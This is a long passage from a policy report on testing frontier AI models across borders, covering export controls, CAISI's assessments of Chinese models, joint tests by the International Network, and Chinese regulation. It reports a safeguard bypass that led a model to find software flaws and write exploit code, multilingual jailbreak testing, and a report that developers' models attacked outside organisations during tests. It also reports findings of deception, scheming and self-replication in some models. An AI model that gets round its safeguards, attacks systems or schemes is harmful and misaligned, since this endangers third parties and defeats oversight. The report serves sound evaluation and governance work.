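The latest US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents it as a way to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total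 processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each.

The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries, including Thailand, where officials fear that buyers pass chips on. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot obtained advanced chips directly and through computing clusters in Thailand. If so, the earlier controls did not prevent Moonshot from building Kimi K3, though they may have slowed the work or made it more expensive.

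Chip controls could still affect testing indirectly by keeping Chinese developers further behind. But they give those developers no reason to accept tests, because a licence depends on who uses the computing power, not on whether the users test their models. To make the controls an incentive, Washington would have to allow sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies that passed, which would defeat the controls' present purpose.

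### Export controls on models

In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves for the first time, in an order that took Fable 5 off the market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

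The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the earlier Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted selected partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong, though this is the company's own account.

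In 18 days, the government thus obtained much of what a testing law would provide. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to work with government testers. OpenAI, which limited the launch of GPT-5.6 that month, also agreed to let the administration screen the model's users, according to Ruwitch and Simon (2026) in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*.

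But these developers were American. An export control can deny a foreign company the use of American models, which may make distillation harder, but it cannot make that company test its own models. It may even weaken the other means of influence. MacCarthy points out that foreign governments have now seen American models become unavailable overnight, which makes it harder to persuade them to give up Chinese ones.

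The letter's legal basis is also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions in which the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. One of the two provisions in the letter concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who types a question and receives an answer never sees the model's weights or code, which makes it hard to call this a release of the technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on similar grounds. The government would have a stronger case for controlling the weights, but the November chip rule formally removed the export category that an earlier rule had created for them.

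### Testing open weights after download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any government with enough computing power can test it. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of its published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly. Because they never used Z.ai's own service, Z.ai could not detect the tests or change the model's answers during them.

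Such tests can reveal what the developer has not measured or has chosen not to publish. Z.ai had released no results on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities or safeguards. CAISI found that the model refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to develop working attacks when the task carried no obvious sign of bad intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had kept private so that no developer could train on it.

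CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek tested three of its models against leading American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI concluded that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. By July 2026, however, Kimi K3 was much cheaper than comparable American models, and American companies were lobbying to keep access to Chinese ones. Kimi K3 was still far behind in hacking. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test of turning browser flaws into attacks, against an average of 76% for the top US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same test and reached step 11 of the simulated network attack, while Kimi K3 reached step 17.

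CAISI also publishes its results much faster now. It tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of the model's release in January 2025, but the Commerce Department's leaders left the results unpublished for months. The GLM-5.2 report came out 22 days after that model's release, and the Kimi K3 assessment came out seven days after Kimi K3's.

Even a fast test can do little more than warn defenders and inform buyers, and it may understate the danger. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place, but anyone with the weights can remove them, and an attacker could train the model further for hacking. Testing without permission also depends on developers continuing to publish weights. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed. If that happens, foreign testers would need permission again.

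### What escapes all four levers

Internal deployment is the most serious gap, because a developer can use a model for months without selling it, hosting it elsewhere or publishing its weights. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI itself was testing a model. Anthropic then reported that its own models had attacked three outside organisations during tests. Both companies discovered the attacks only days or weeks later. Californian law requires large developers to explain how they decide on internal use, but no foreign government can use any of the four levers to demand the same from Moonshot. A strict market access condition could widen this gap if a developer kept its strongest model for its own research and sold a weaker one.

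Military models are also out of reach, because armies do not need foreign customers and governments usually exempt their own forces. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. Tests of civilian models still provide some information about military capabilities. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the Chinese military has adopted Chinese open-weight models, so CAISI's results indicate the minimum capabilities available to that military.

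People can keep using model weights they have already copied, whatever a regulator later decides. If Kimi K3 failed a test or were banned, the large American hosts would remove it, but it would stay on private servers and retrained versions would keep spreading.

Finally, some developers need little from the country that makes the rule. Foreign regulators have almost no leverage over a company that sells mainly at home, trains on domestic or smuggled chips and keeps its weights private. Moonshot is more exposed to foreign rules because it wants foreign users.

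### How much time a partial regime buys

These gaps limit the effect of a partial regime, meaning one that at least one major AI power has not joined. Suppose every American developer is inside the regime and every Chinese developer is outside it, and an American company finishes a model with a dangerous new ability in January. The company would have released the model at once, but officials block the release completely. If Chinese developers are five months behind and release what they build, the ability becomes available in June anyway. The regime has delayed it by five months, and stricter rules for American companies could not delay it much longer.

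The size of the gap depends on what researchers measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, has compared Chinese models with American ones, and the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, give two more estimates, based on the release dates of the American models that GLM-5.2 matched.

| Comparison | Lag |
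|---|---|
| Chinese and US models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2, overall ability (CAISI) | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber ability (CAISI) | about 4 months |

A reasonable current range is therefore four to seven months. The network simulation fits the lower end. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the simulation. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the best American models by then succeeded in six or seven. The gap may have narrowed since then. Franzen (2026) reported in October, in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, that Moonshot's next model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index. A high general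 score does not prove equal skill at hacking, as Kimi K3's results showed.

The testing regime can also change the gap between American and Chinese developers. If Chinese developers learn by distilling American models, blocking a release denies them a model to learn from and may keep them behind for longer. If testing slows American research as well as releases, Chinese developers catch up sooner. Testing also takes up part of the gap. If the gap is four months and testing takes one, defenders have three months left to act on the result.

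The head start recurs with each new ability as long as the gap lasts, but how useful it is depends on the danger. In three months, software companies can find and repair many flaws, especially with help from the model that found them, although hospitals and small utilities often install repairs late. Three months is much too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine against a new biological weapon.

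## What have governments achieved by testing together voluntarily?

A law that requires tests in one country does not oblige officials elsewhere to trust the results. Nine countries and the EU have worked on this problem since November 2024 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their testing bodies have run three joint tests and agreed on written guidance for one common type of evaluation. They have not agreed on what score counts as dangerous. Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests, is still a proposal.

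### What the International Network is

The members of the international network of AI safety institutes are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China is not a member. The plan for the network dates from the Seoul summit of May 2024, where governments listed what cooperation between their institutes "may include", such as coordinated research and exchanges of tests. They set no specific goals or mechanisms, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

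The Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. In its mission statement, it planned to run joint tests and to share results from members' own evaluations "as appropriate", so each member decides what to share. The Network cannot set a threshold, block a release or make a company hand over a model. The EU has some of these powers, but they come from the AI Act.

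At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members adopted the present name, which drops the word "safety", and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects a renewed focus on the science of measurement, which has to keep pace with the technology.

### The first joint test: three institutes, one model, different scores

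In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The other members commented. The aim was more to compare the testers than to learn about the model, so the institutes used well-known public benchmarks, two of which were already too easy to show differences between strong models.

One was GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Yet Singapore recorded 89.9% correct answers, the UK 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs to find out why. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they traced the gap to differences in how each team's software picked the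 final answer out of the model's text and in how much text the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, checks whether a model invents answers to questions that a passage of text does not answer. The United States measured 82.7 out of 100, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. The scores differed this time mainly because the American team had spent longer on its instructions to the model and let it reason before answering, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions and did not let it reason first.

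Neither approach is wrong, but the difference would matter in law. Suppose a treaty restricted every model that scored above 80 on a test of dangerous abilities. With a spread like this one, the model would be restricted under the American testers' score but not under the British or Singaporean scores, even though all three teams had worked honestly. Engineers can remove a software error by comparing code, but to remove a difference in elicitation, governments have to agree in advance how much effort testers should put into eliciting a model's abilities.

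### The second and third tests

The United States is not listed as a participant in either of the later exercises. The Network announced the second on 10 February 2025, three weeks after President Trump took office. The other nine members took part in both exercises, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

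The second exercise examined safeguards rather than capabilities. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English and Telugu. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or for private information, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its rules, which is known as jailbreaking. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and they were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

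The exercise also tested the use of another AI model to grade answers, a shortcut that most large evaluations now depend on. The model's grades differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. It often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The tested model advised the user to consult a lawyer but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The grading model accepted this answer, although the human reviewer did not.

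Even a perfectly translated prompt did not always test the same thing. One prompt about intellectual property involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, noted that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer an attempt at misuse. A government that adopts another country's test of safeguards may therefore end up judging models by that country's law.

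The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, which had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one agent behaved safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35%. Two grading models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, which made automatic grading less reliable for agents than it had been for most languages in the second exercise.

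The UK led the other part, on hacking. British, EU and Australian testers ran two open models on two sets of practice problems, Cybench and the easier Intercode, and varied one setting at a time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found that most of the settings had little effect. The clearest exception was temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. One model solved fewer problems at high temperatures, while the other hardly changed. (The full report identifies the sensitive model as Model E, but AISI's summary identifies it as Model F.)

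Results also varied between attempts at the same problem. On 57% of the Intercode problems, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. The other model did so on 49%. The testers also found faults in the simulated computers in 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, and these faults may have lowered the scores.

Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The testers warned that this might not hold for stronger models, and nine months later Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. If a treaty had fixed the token limit based on the evidence from July 2025, its tests would have badly underestimated the models of the following spring.

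The three exercises therefore gave the members practical experience of how scores go wrong, but much less information about dangerous models. None of them covered biological weapons or loss of human control, and every model the organisers named was already public. The United States, which has more frontier developers than any other member, joined only the first exercise, although the hacking test used a version of Cybench CAISI had built. CAISI has since done its most consequential joint testing, such as that of Kimi K3, with AISI alone.

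### What the members have agreed on paper

American officials returned to a leading role in December 2025, when CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight points of consensus that the members then published. Most are rules of good science. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so others can repeat the work, state how uncertain the result is and check the model's transcripts for errors. They should also say whether they tried to measure the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use. That distinction would have explained much of the gap on SQuAD 2.0.

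The meeting left five questions open:

- Should every evaluation rest on a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money and staff are short?
- Which information should they share, and which should they withhold?
- How flexible should templates for reports be?
- How should evaluators test a whole AI system, with its tools and filters, rather than the model alone?

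The first of these is a serious gap for anyone who wants binding rules, because nobody can justify a threshold without some account of the harm.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who do not work for the developer, and it covers tests that software grades automatically. An evaluator who follows it works roughly as follows:

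1. Define the ability to measure, and choose an existing benchmark that is neither too easy nor likely to have been in the model's training data.
2. Split the questions into three separate groups. The evaluator uses two to five questions to explore, about 70–80% of the total to improve the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Otherwise the evaluator may tune the prompts to the very questions that produce the reported result.
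3. Record the settings, including the temperature, the company that hosts the model and whether its safeguards are on.
4. Run each question several times, and check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement.
5. Keep the full logs and look through them for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online, and for signs that the model knew it was in a test.

If the three institutes had followed such a procedure in 2024, they would probably have found out sooner why their maths scores differed. But the document leaves out most of the tests that matter for dangerous abilities. It does not cover tests of agents (such as AISI's simulated network attack), tests of safeguards, tests of a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, or studies of how much a model helps a human carry out a task. It also does not cover how to interpret results.

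Some of this work has begun. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will turn to agents next. Three institutes have also each published answers to questions raised in San Diego. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods, with exceptions for material such as biological test questions and successful jailbreaks. France's advised evaluators to start with the decision a test will inform, and Singapore's discussed how to test whole systems.

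### How close is mutual recognition?

Mutual recognition would save work for developers and governments. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes it for the Network, so that a model that one institute has tested would gain credibility with all of them. The article also warns that institutes could become too dependent on each other, since a diplomatic quarrel might end the cooperation. A small country that had closed its own laboratory because it trusted American tests would then be unable to test models itself.

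Governments would have to take several steps before they reached that point, and they have completed few of them.

| Step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agree on methods | Done for automated tests; planned for agents |
| Show that different testers get matching results | Done on a small scale in the joint exercises |
| Share results from national tests | At each member's discretion |
| Agree on dangerous levels of ability | Not done |
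| Accept another member's results in place of one's own | Proposed only |

The last two steps need not come in that order. *Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on cooperation between the UK's AISI and the EU's AI Office, suggests aligning methods so that each side can recognise the other's risk measurements, while each adapts its thresholds to its own needs. The EU could accept a British finding that a model completed an attack in three out of ten attempts and still disagree with the UK about whether that was tolerable. This is a more realistic goal than a common verdict because governments need not accept the same level of risk.

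Governments would still have to share sensitive details to rely on each other's tests. Before relying on a British test under the AI Act, the AI Office would want to know which version of the model AISI had tested, how hard it had tried to elicit the model's capabilities and what the logs contained. The developer would also have to consent, because AISI depends on agreements with developers. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that both institutes would benefit from sharing some categories of information with the Network, withholding others and deciding the rest case by case.

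The present American scheme makes it harder for other members to recognize American results. Its cyber benchmark is classified and its framework is unpublished, so they cannot judge whether a result meets the standards all members have agreed on. They could accept the result on trust, as allies do with some intelligence, but the public could not check it.

### Does shared measurement lead to binding rules?

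The case for the Network is that governments cannot enforce a common limit until they can measure the same thing. The Llama test showed how far three friendly, competent institutes could differ, and how quickly they could correct a simple error once they compared their work. Binding rules already use this kind of science. The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid, and the Network's document, which cites that requirement, gives evaluators practical ways to meet it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also cites the Network's second exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) as evidence that safety training can be less effective in languages other than English.

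One objection is that the members have cooperated only where agreement required them to give up little. In December 2025 the Network dropped "safety" from its name, as the news service MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The new name alone is weak evidence for the objection, because the American and British institutes had already removed the word from their own names and the Network had made no hard commitments under the old one.

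When the Network launched, its members listed common approaches to interpreting tests among their four priorities and issued a joint statement on assessing risks, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), but the guidance of July 2026 excludes interpretation. The members took 20 months to finish a first document on the easier subject, and several generations of models appeared in that time, though it may be sensible to begin there.

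The members also differ about what the Network is for. American officials stated in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that they take part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and to help industry develop voluntary standards. A network with that purpose can still produce good measurement science, but it is unlikely to be where countries negotiate limits with China.

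The Network has made real progress on common measurement, one of the four parts of a testing regime. It has done almost nothing about the other three (coverage, access and consequences), and its guidance does not commit members to work on them later.

### What companies have promised

At the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies also pledged to publish risk frameworks, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an independent evaluator. The 12 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and four smaller developers.

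METR's list includes no Chinese developers. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories, and it released GLM-5.2 without cyber or safeguard results. Z.ai and the other companies that did not publish faced no formal consequence for missing the pledge.

Still, the pledge may have achieved more than these figures show. California and New York now require large developers to publish similar frameworks, and the EU's Code requires the same of its signatories. The biggest companies had already written such documents by the time lawmakers acted, so they could hardly call them impossible. This is better evidence than anything in the Network's record that a voluntary practice can become binding. But it happened only where governments were willing to legislate, and the new requirements kept the pledge's main weakness, since companies still choose most of their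 own tests and limits.

The US government has since obtained a more specific promise. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) says it centres on independent audits and internal controls. In December a White House task force gave the companies until 31 December to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place, and until 31 January 2027 to have internal controls and independent review committees. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) notes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses these deadlines. Even so, outsiders will be able to see within weeks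 whether each company has hired an evaluator, which most earlier pledges did not allow.

Britain's latest initiative is much vaguer. In September 2026 King Charles invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland, and confidential talks followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, published the resulting ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. They call for "prudence at the frontier", human accountability and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, and its summary includes no required test, threshold or deadline.

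It is unclear who has promised what. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but the foundation describes people from these companies only as participants. Neither account names a Chinese developer.

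## Does China test its models, and would it accept foreign tests?

Chinese developers have joined few of the voluntary schemes abroad, but at home they must pass a test before they can offer a chatbot to the public. The test mainly checks whether the chatbot produces content that the authorities forbid. Some state-backed laboratories also test for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, though the law does not require developers to run such tests. Chinese officials say they want common international safety standards, but they have not publicly offered foreign testers access to unreleased Chinese models.

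### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, and exempt models that a company or laboratory uses only internally. A company must assess the security of any service that could influence public opinion, as almost any general chatbot could, and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

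The company tests the service itself or hires an outside firm to do it. It then sends the CAC's provincial office the results, its test questions, the keywords it blocks and a description of its training data, and lets officials try the service. If the provincial office approves, it passes the file to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision. The CAC publishes a list of the services that have passed, but not their scores.

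The pass marks come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. In February 2024 it published basic requirements for generative AI, which later became the basis of a national standard. The requirements list 31 risks in five groups. One group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The other four cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

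Under the 2024 requirements, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate ones, with at least 300 questions in each sample. The limit on refusing legitimate questions stops companies from passing with a chatbot that avoids every political subject.

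These tests measure what a chatbot declines to say and don't measure the underlying model's capabilities, so a model that can complete AISI's simulated network attack could pass them easily. The 2024 document did tell developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for any of these risks.

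The CAC could still build on the filing system to test for dangerous capabilities. The system already covers every major public chatbot, gives officials access, and prevents services that fail from launching. Neither American nor EU law requires official approval before a launch. But the system lacks a way to measure severe risks. TC260 would have to add tasks and thresholds for them, and developers would have to hand over versions of their models with the safeguards removed. The CAC would also need testers who can do more than type questions into a chatbot.

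Even then, the filing rules would not cover models used only inside the company that developed them, and they probably would not cover models whose developers published the weights without running a public service in China. Enforcement could also be weak, since provinces compete to attract AI companies. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, some local governments under-reported emissions to protect their industries until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

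### What China has done about severe risks

TC260 has also issued AI safety governance frameworks, which are guidance rather than law. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the 2024 version did not rule out that a future AI system might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), a newer framework warns that AI's progress may accelerate itself.

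Chinese officials therefore take loss of control seriously, at least on paper. But the 2024 and 2025 frameworks set no test result at which a developer must stop. GCSP reports, though only in passing, that TC260 has a separate tier for advanced systems trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the threshold in California and New York. If so, Chinese and American regulators could start from a similar list of models.

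In May 2026 the CAC and other authorities issued more specific guidelines for AI agents. Under these, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards also let developers commission outside safety assessments and envisage independent researchers testing open models. This would give outside testers a recognised role, but only if the developer invites them or the weights are public.

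The most detailed Chinese work on severe risks comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. In July 2025 they published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets two limits for each danger. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment. To decide whether a model has crossed a line, evaluators consider where it will run, who or what might cause harm, and whether the model has the abilities the harm would require.

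In a technical report the same month, the laboratory used the framework to test Chinese and American models for seven dangers. It found that no model crossed a red line.

| Danger | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No model over the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research by AI | No model over the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Some reasoning models over the yellow line |
| Deception and scheming | Some reasoning models over the yellow line |
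| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models over the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Testers could not rule out that most models were over the yellow line |

The seventh danger was collusion between AI systems. The finding on cyberattack went out of date nine months later, when Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack. Still, the report shows that a Chinese institute can test for much the same dangers as its Western counterparts and publish the results, and that it accepts the idea of a limit at which development should stop.

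GCSP says the framework requires tests before release, but it applies only to developers that choose to adopt it. Shanghai AI Laboratory also builds its own models, so it isn't a fully independent tester. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments that include safety testing. But a year later, METR's list of companies with published risk frameworks included no Chinese developer.

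### Will a new law require tests?

China still has no general AI law, as Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on one. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the filing system does not cover.

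To reassure companies, Wang also promised transition periods to reduce the burden of compliance and regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out products under supervision with lighter rules, according to ifeng's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026). Developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Neither Caixin nor ifeng mentions a compulsory test for dangerous capabilities or a date for the law. In July, the agency had already promised to speed up the law, according to IT Home's *NDRC to Speed Up the AI Law* (2026), so the November announcement is weak evidence that a law is close.

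The government has given mixed signals about how open Chinese models will remain. In July MacCarthy reported that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed. Since then, several leading developers have published their models' weights. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026) lists Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as examples, and presents open weights as a Chinese strength. Wang said in November that the government would keep encouraging open development. ifeng cites a study by MIT and Hugging Face in which Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, ahead of the American share of 15.8%.

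There are exceptions, such as Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025 only through its own services. A company can make that choice for commercial reasons, so it isn't evidence of a government order. The recent releases show that China has not closed all of its best models, but officials could still be drafting a rule to do so.

### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes

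China's counterpart to AISI and CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions. It did not seem to have the structure to test frontier models itself.

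CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, with Tsinghua University at its centre. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Its leaders say the government supports it, which Singer and colleagues consider credible, although the exact relationship is unclear. By bringing the institutions together, the government gained a voice in international discussions without having to choose one official tester or impose new duties on its companies.

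Several of its members do test models, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. They test for outputs ranging from content that might damage China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this testing is sometimes unclear.

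There is little sign that CnAISDA has become a testing body since then. A September 2026 Straits Times article on how China was preparing for loss of control over AI discusses the CAC and the foreign ministry but not CnAISDA. China is still not a member of the International Network. CnAISDA's coalition structure would not prevent China from joining, since Canada and France also built their institutes as coalitions and both have taken part in the Network's joint tests. China could send Shanghai AI Laboratory to a joint exercise without creating a new agency.

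### China's preferred route to international rules

China's official policy is to negotiate AI rules through the United Nations and other bodies open to every country. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, proposed in October 2023, called for a system of risk-based tests and assessments. According to The Straits Times, President Xi Jinping said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

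China also proposed a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. Xinhua's *China accelerates establishment of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported in June that work on founding it was speeding up. The organisation was founded in Shanghai later that year, and by September Singapore was considering an invitation to join. China presents it as a response to developing countries' demands for a greater say in AI. It is too early to tell whether the organisation will work on testing.

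The planning agency's position in November was close to what the International Network already does. Sina Finance's *AI Safety Requires All Countries to Act Together* (2026) quotes Wang calling for countries to develop safety standards jointly within a multilateral framework and to coordinate warnings about software flaws and other risks. Wang also pointed out that a Chinese model had helped handle an international security incident, apparently a reference to Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2.

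Two weeks later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a longer statement of China's approach. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans intended and might even threaten human survival.

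Jacques Thibodeau's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the *Qiushi* essay the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet of that authority. Thibodeau adds that some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slower development. The journal is very unlikely to have printed such a warning if the leadership considered the subject absurd or off limits, though an essay in *Qiushi* is not a rule.

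The essay's passages on cooperation are more useful for predicting what China would accept. Qing Yuan complains that countries have no basis for recognising each other's audit standards or risk categories, and that distrust between major powers has held up joint risk assessment. The essay calls for rules that work together across borders, but it insists that each country may choose its own form of regulation and rejects a "single regulatory template". Under this approach, China could recognise a foreign test result while keeping its own thresholds, much as *Looking ahead* proposed for Britain and the EU.

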